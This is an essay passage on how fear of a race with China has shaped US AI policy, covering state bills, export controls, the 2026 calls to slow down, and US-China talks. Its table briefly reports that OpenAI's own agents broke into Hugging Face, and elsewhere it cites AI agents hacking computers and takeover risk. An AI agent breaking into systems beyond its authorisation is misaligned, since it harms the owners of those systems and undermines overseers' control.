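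In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangers before release. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave a different reason, that it covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. The warning about China may have helped create opposition, but it should not be credited with the veto. A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53.

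The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further that November. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission was using the security version of the rejoinder to ask for public funding. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

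According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Critics of the commission said that it had mistaken China's aims and that the project would provoke the rival it was supposed to beat. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war, loss of control and coups was partly a reply to proposals of this kind. Schmidt also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in his 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, arguing that China would probably sabotage it. He was still worried about China, as he had been in 2023, but had concluded that an open American push for superintelligence was a bad way to deal with it.

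### The 2025 action plan

The Trump administration preferred to let private companies build AI. The day after the January 2025 inauguration, Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". DeepSeek had just released R1. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own.

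R1 doesn't show that Biden's order delayed American developers. OpenAI had released o1, a similar model, four months before R1, while the order was in force. The order's main requirement for the largest developers was that they report their safety tests to the government. R1 did show that China was closer to the United States in AI than many Americans had thought, which is a reason to care about small delays, but Sacks still needed evidence that the order had caused one.

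The administration then asked for advice on an AI action plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, including in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. It gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, to buy more AI for government offices, and to let companies train on copyrighted work. Chinese developers might well gain an advantage if they could freely use books that American developers had to pay for, but the copyright proposal would save OpenAI money whether or not China was racing to build AI.

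America's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulations, speeding up construction and discouraging state AI laws. It also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, so it does not treat every safety measure as helping China.

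Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan appeared. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum predict that one country's talk of racing weakens advocates of restraint in the other. The remark fits that prediction, though it comes from only one person.

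### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, as Abiri records in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and let China pull ahead.

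A decent argument against the patchwork of state laws is that complying with fifty different laws costs a company more than complying with a single good one. That argument doesn't depend on China. But the bill would have removed the patchwork without adding federal safety rules, leaving large areas of AI without any specific law. The only justification left for that part was competition with China.

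Some opponents of the ten-year ban feared China as much as its supporters did. Amodei, who has often called for keeping AI out of authoritarian hands, argued publicly against the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose state of Tennessee had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians, sponsored the amendment to remove it. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1.

In August Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen's firm launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, remarks that the president accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet. That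 is a little unkind, but the order of events matters, because a government that wanted one national standard could have passed it before displacing the state laws.

### Selling chips to China

Chip companies have used the same reasoning to defend selling to China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly argued that if Nvidia didn't supply Chinese customers, Huawei would. Sacks agreed that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own.

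The simplest form of this argument is that refusing to sell chips to China is futile because another supplier would step in. The sellers add that this would be worse for America, since Huawei would earn the money and improve its chips. Their opponents also fear China, but conclude that the chips should be withheld. Amodei supports strict controls because he thinks China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

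There is now some evidence on whether Huawei can fill the gap. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, speaking nearly a year later, described a "paucity of orders" for the chip. He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry and were probably many years behind.

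The main argument for selling American chips to China was that sales would discourage Huawei. If China builds its own chips even when it is allowed to buy American ones, sales won't do much to discourage Huawei, and export controls are not the only reason it is growing. But if Chinese chips are many years behind, Huawei can't yet replace what Nvidia would have sold.

Chinese companies also seem unable to get enough good chips at home. They rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which can legally buy chips that China can't, and companies rarely go to that much trouble for something they can buy at home. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented computing power could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. To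 replace all of it, China would have to increase its other supplies by a third on the first figure (0.25/0.75) and by half on the second. These figures are projections, and the institute favours tight controls.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this kind of renting. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) explains that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users, and that exports of advanced chips to five countries need extra licences. Huang had resigned a few days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Those suspicions are unconfirmed, and even if true, they wouldn't show that he was wrong about Huawei.

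### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 AI industry employees issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In August Zuckerberg was still taking the opposite position, urging the government to lower barriers to open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies can use them too, so open models do more for American influence than for an American lead.

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman and Musk backed him. The people who stood to gain most from building AI were now asking for a way to build it more slowly, which was a strange turn in the history of the rejoinder.

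Trump refused and, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that wouldn't happen. He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He also called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, in a telephone call that Huang put on loudspeaker at a conference, and said that AI's critics were playing into the hands of people who wanted to stop it, possibly including China.

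He sounded milder after the Democrats won the midterm elections. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, but wouldn't accept rules that put the country in "a deep second position". "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", he said, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He also said that the United States was leading and that China had no guardrails at all.

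Ross Douthat told Trump in an interview that people who run AI companies speak of a 10 percent chance that the technology destroys humanity. Trump replied that China would have it anyway, and that the risk wasn't as real as people said and could be managed. The first reply is no reason to add a second dangerous system to the Chinese one. The second, if true, would answer the objection whatever China does.

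Trump's claim about Chinese guardrails is wrong, as Douthat partly pointed out when he mentioned the guardrails of a totalitarian state. A country that is ahead also has more room for safety rules than one that is behind. A long unilateral moratorium might put the United States in a deep second place, but nobody expects light rules to do so, so Trump's condition excludes much less than he seems to think.

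On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but Trump, who had feared that regulation would help China, accepted outside audits in principle. If the six companies can undergo audits without losing to China, it is hard to see why a law requiring the same audits would make them lose, unless they don't intend to do the audits properly.

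### Talking to China

The rejoinder usually assumes that China would refuse any agreement. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title doesn't mean they are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense. China confirmed the same arrangements the next day but called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

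The incident channel is a modest plan, but it would still take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American company hasn't reported. The two governments would then have to agree, Triolo said, on which incidents were serious enough to share. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Some of the American laws that come closest to requiring such reports are state laws like California's SB 53, and the December order directed the Justice Department to oppose laws of that kind.

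Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* cites people familiar with the talks who said the channel was still not working in mid-November. The governments had planned further AI talks, on safeguards against misuse, around a summit in Shenzhen that week.

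Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's statement is vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

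The new understanding resembles one from 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new one is broader, but it would be very hard to check, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's advice or just approved it. It also covers only how the two armies use AI, so it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

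The talks show that China will negotiate about AI risks while it competes, which some users of the rejoinder don't concede, but they don't show that it would accept a slowdown. The United States didn't test whether China would go further. In Shenzhen, Trump told the assembled leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Americans who say after this that a treaty is hopeless because Beijing won't agree leave out their own government's opposition. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

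### Research on lobbying

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, on whose work Transformer's article is largely based, find that companies have used the story of a race with China to obtain military contracts as well as to avoid rules. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, around the time Wang was warning a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake and that America should build a trillion dollars' worth of computing infrastructure. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

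Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, focuses on the use of the race with China as an argument against regulation, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He argues that this depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three and thinks the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story.

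Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A defender of the rejoinder can reply that losing a month matters more when the lead is small, so Abiri also needs his second point, that good rules cause little delay. He overstates this point when he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, since subsidies also helped both companies a lot. But his argument works even if regulation doesn't speed companies up, as long as the delay is small compared with the danger the rules remove. That seems likely for rules like SB 53.

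His third point is the most useful. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Americans whether an American or a Chinese company released it. If capabilities spread as quickly as he says, a country that drops its safeguards to stay ahead will soon face the same unsafe systems in other people's hands.

### Interests and evidence

This research makes it reasonable to distrust some of the people who use the rejoinder, because their interest makes their word weaker evidence. But it can't show that what they say about China is false, just as the fact that dentists profit from repairing teeth doesn't show that a patient's teeth are healthy.

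Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that a certain bill would cost the United States its lead. A lobbyist tells you that it would. Lobbyists for this industry might say so 95 percent of the time when it is true and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. After hearing him, you should put the chance at

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 31%

so he has told you almost nothing. If an analyst with no stake in the matter would say it 80 percent of the time when true and 20 percent when false, her warning should raise the chance to about 63 percent. The percentages are invented, but the lobbyist's warning never lowers the figure in this example. A critic who treats his interest as proof that the bill is harmless makes a mistake in the opposite direction.

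The same reasoning gives extra weight to people who speak against their interests, as Amodei and Altman seemed to do in September. But it shouldn't be too much, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could benefit companies already in front, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who might like a responsible image.

Critics of the race also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funded two of the policy institutes behind Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. If Andreessen's investments are a reason to discount his argument, this funding is a reason to discount the critics' arguments a little too, but the evidence both sides offer still needs to be examined.

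People's interests may also follow from their beliefs. Aschenbrenner could have started his fund because his own essay convinced him, in which case his investments show that he was sincere. The fund would become a problem if he later had reason to change his mind, because a billion dollars would depend on his not changing it.

### People who have argued both ways

Several of the people in these disputes have argued for haste at one time and for restraint at another.

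| Person | For haste | For restraint | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Launched xAI in July 2023 | Signed the pause letter in March 2023 and backed Amodei in 2026 | In 2023, he became an owner |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's 2025 submission on beating China | Proposed licences for powerful AI in 2023 and backed Amodei in 2026 | By 2026, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face |
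| Dario Amodei | Urged democracies in 2024 to build quickly and stay ahead | Called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 | He thought AI was starting to speed up its own development |
| Alexandr Wang | "America Must Win the AI War", 2025 | Warned in November 2026 about losing control | AI had become more capable, and he had moved from Scale AI to Meta |
| Scott Bessent | Wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the standard | Led the talks with China later that year | Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue |

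The last column lists events that came between the earlier and later positions, but they may not be the reasons for the change. Changing one's mind isn't a fault, and some of these positions are compatible. Amodei still wants democracies to keep their lead while everyone slows down. Bessent still says that American companies must stay ahead to defend against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Wang wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and asked researchers to leave the "default path", but this is less than asking his employer to stop.

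Those who moved towards restraint did so mostly because of what AI had done or was about to do, not because they had learned that China was slowing down. This suggests that their case for building never rested only on the prediction about China. They had also thought the danger was distant or small enough to be worth risking, and when they came to doubt that, they looked for a way to include China in the slowdown.

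### The users' best defence

A fair defender of the rejoinder would concede that it was a poor reply to consent forms for facial recognition, and that it doesn't show that safety tests or incident reports would mean losing the race. The defender would also concede that people with something to sell have used it too freely. But the defender could say that these points don't weaken it as an argument against a unilateral stop.

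She could add that many of those who feared a Chinese lead had little money at stake. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to slow China down, even though this cost one of America's most valuable companies money, and Transformer shows that staff who worried about AGI helped persuade them. The cynical view that owners invented the fear to enrich themselves can't explain these controls.

The defender might also say that governments have to decide before they have proof, and that the Soviet germ programme kept growing while Western governments trusted a treaty. This is a good reason to insist on inspections. It would also justify an American refusal to stop alone, and perhaps heavy spending on computer security and chip controls. It doesn't support Trump's refusal in Shenzhen to consider any international rules, because the defender worries that China will carry on without such rules.
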